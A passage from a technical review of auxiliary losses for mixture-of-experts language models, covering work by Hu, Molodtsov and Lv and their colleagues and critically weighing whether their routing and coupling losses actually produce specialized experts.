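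Hu and colleagues measured specialization by how similar activations were, how sharp routing was and how consistently tokens were assigned to the same experts. Between steps 9,000 and 10,000, 71.9% of tokens kept the same top expert when the model was trained with their losses, and 69.9% did without them. Stable assignments would make an expert's role easier to study, but these measures don't identify that role.

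In fine-tuning, the losses raised average scores by 3.8 to 4.6 points across three models. In another experiment, which fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the model's HumanEval score rose from 92.07 to 95.73, or six more of the test's 164 problems. It also solved one more problem in a set of 500 mathematics problems.

A 2026 study of depth routing, in which a router selects the tokens that receive further computation, distinguishes loss terms that keep training stable from terms that prescribe the routing policy. Losses that specified which tokens should receive computation made its model worse. By this distinction, the z-loss is a stability term, while the variance loss prescribes part of the policy, because it rewards decisive choices even when they don't reduce the prediction loss. That could explain why the variance loss did harm in pretraining. But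 the cross-layer loss also rewards decisive choices, and it helped, so the distinction alone doesn't predict which losses will work.

### Balance between groups, differences within them

Some designs divide the experts into groups, often one per device, and pick the same number from each group for every token. This keeps the devices equally busy, but experts in different groups may learn the same things. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, try to prevent this by adding two terms to the usual balancing loss:

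extra loss = 0.05·Σ pᵢ² over the selected experts − 0.1·Σ pᵢ² over all experts

The first term is supposed to even out the groups, and the second to make experts within a group differ. A sum of squares is smallest when probabilities are equal, so the first term favours equality among the selected experts and the second favours concentration. The selected experts appear in both sums, so the terms partly cancel:

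extra loss = −0.05·Σ pᵢ² over the selected experts − 0.1·Σ pᵢ² over the others

With these coefficients, the first term only halves the reward for concentrating probability on the selected experts. The selection rule already equalises the number of tokens per group, so the term isn't needed for that either.

Molodtsov and colleagues prove that if all experts have the same average probability, more concentrated routing makes the choice of expert more informative about the token. However, this is true of any consistent rule, so a router that sorted words by their first letter could also make the choice of expert highly informative.

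In a language model with about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 49 billion tokens, perplexity was 2.977 with groups alone, 2.972 with the first term added, 2.960 with the second and 2.950 with both. The standard deviation between runs of the main models was about 0.02, so the separate contributions of the two terms could be due to chance.

They also pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 58.5 billion tokens and compared it with OLMoE trained on the same text. Their model had lower perplexity in 10 of 11 domains. The standard deviation of the experts' loads fell from 25.7% to 15.3% of the average load. MMLU scores rose from 21–25% to about 26% in the three subject areas reported, but guessing would give 25%. The average similarity between experts' representations fell only from 0.609 to 0.584, with standard deviations of 0.158 and 0.105. OLMoE has no groups, so the comparison doesn't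 separate the effect of the new terms from the effect of grouping.

The groups of experts in an image model from the same paper come closest to having roles that a person could name. In attention maps, one group of experts focused on hands and a rail, another on light-coloured objects, another on dark ones and the last on body parts. These descriptions are plausible, but Molodtsov and colleagues did not test whether they predict the groups' behaviour on new images. Every part of an image uses one expert from each group, so the groups don't divide the image between them and at most respond to the same parts in different ways.

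### Orthogonal outputs are not specialization

In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) object to treating orthogonality as specialization. Making experts' outputs orthogonal doesn't limit how strongly each expert responds to a token. If one expert outputs (1, 0) for every token and another always outputs (0, 1), their outputs are orthogonal, but neither expert distinguishes code from law. Orthogonal vectors are also easy to find in a space with thousands of dimensions, so orthogonality may be weak evidence that experts have learned useful differences. Lv and colleagues add that fine-tuning results like those of Guo and colleagues don't justify the claim that more specialization is always better.

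Their alternative is a coupling loss, which measures whether each expert responds most strongly to the kind of token the router sends it. Running every token through every expert would take too much computation, so they use the router's vector for an expert as a stand-in for that expert's tokens. They add a little random noise to each vector, multiply it by the gate weights of every expert, and measure the length of each result. With 64 experts, this takes 4,096 measurements per layer, however many tokens are in the batch. In their experiments, the loss slowed training by less than 1%.

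The loss uses each expert's response to its own vector as a baseline. It penalises any of that expert's responses to other vectors, and any of the other experts' responses to that expert's vector, that exceed α times the baseline.

Suppose expert 1 responds to its own vector with a strength of 10 and to expert 2's vector with 6, while expert 2 responds to its own vector with 7 and to expert 1's with 8. With α = 1, the only violation is that expert 2 responds more strongly to expert 1's vector than to its own, so the penalty before averaging is 8 − 7 = 1. With α = 0.5, the limits fall from 10 and 7 to 5 and 3.5. The responses of 6 and 8 each exceed both limits, and the penalty rises to 11. A smaller α therefore pushes the experts to differ more.

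Ahrac and colleagues found that some coupling arises without this loss. But in Lv and colleagues' ordinary model, some responses to the wrong vector were more than four times as strong as the matching response to the right one.

### How much specialization is best

Lv and colleagues tested the coupling loss in pretraining, always together with a balancing loss. In models with 3 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, trained on 500 billion tokens, the coupling loss raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks. In models with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, it raised the MMLU score from 63.5 to 64.6 and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 47.2 to 49.1. In the smaller models, the balancing loss changed by only about a thousandth of its value, so the load stayed about as even as it was without the coupling loss.

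The experiments with α are more informative because they vary the degree of separation and keep the rest of the loss the same. With 64 experts, Lv and colleagues got the best results with an α of 1. The stricter values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 did worse than 1 but still beat the ordinary model. Looser values helped less, with a limited gain at 2 and almost none at 3. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5.

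Their explanation is that the router has to find eight experts that work well together for any token. If there are few experts and each is narrow, some tokens may have no suitable combination. With more experts, each can be narrower without leaving such gaps. This is plausible, but the larger models also had twice as many layers, which may account for some of the difference. Shared experts might change the best value too, since they could handle the general work and let the others specialise.

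The results are better evidence than an ordinary comparison with and without a loss, because they show that performance does not simply rise with separation. They still don't prove that specialization caused the gains, because the coupling loss also aligns the router with the experts, and changing α affects both this alignment and the experts' separation. Better routing could improve predictions even if the experts' roles were no clearer.

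Lv and colleagues' evidence of specialization is also geometric. In a two-dimensional projection, each expert's gate weights formed clearer clusters with the loss than without it. They also tracked the distance between neighbouring router vectors during training and found that it grows as α falls. This is a useful check that the loss is working, but it is not independent evidence that the experts do different work, because the loss itself pushes these vectors apart. Models that differ only in α would suit labelling and removal tests well, but Lv and colleagues did not run any.
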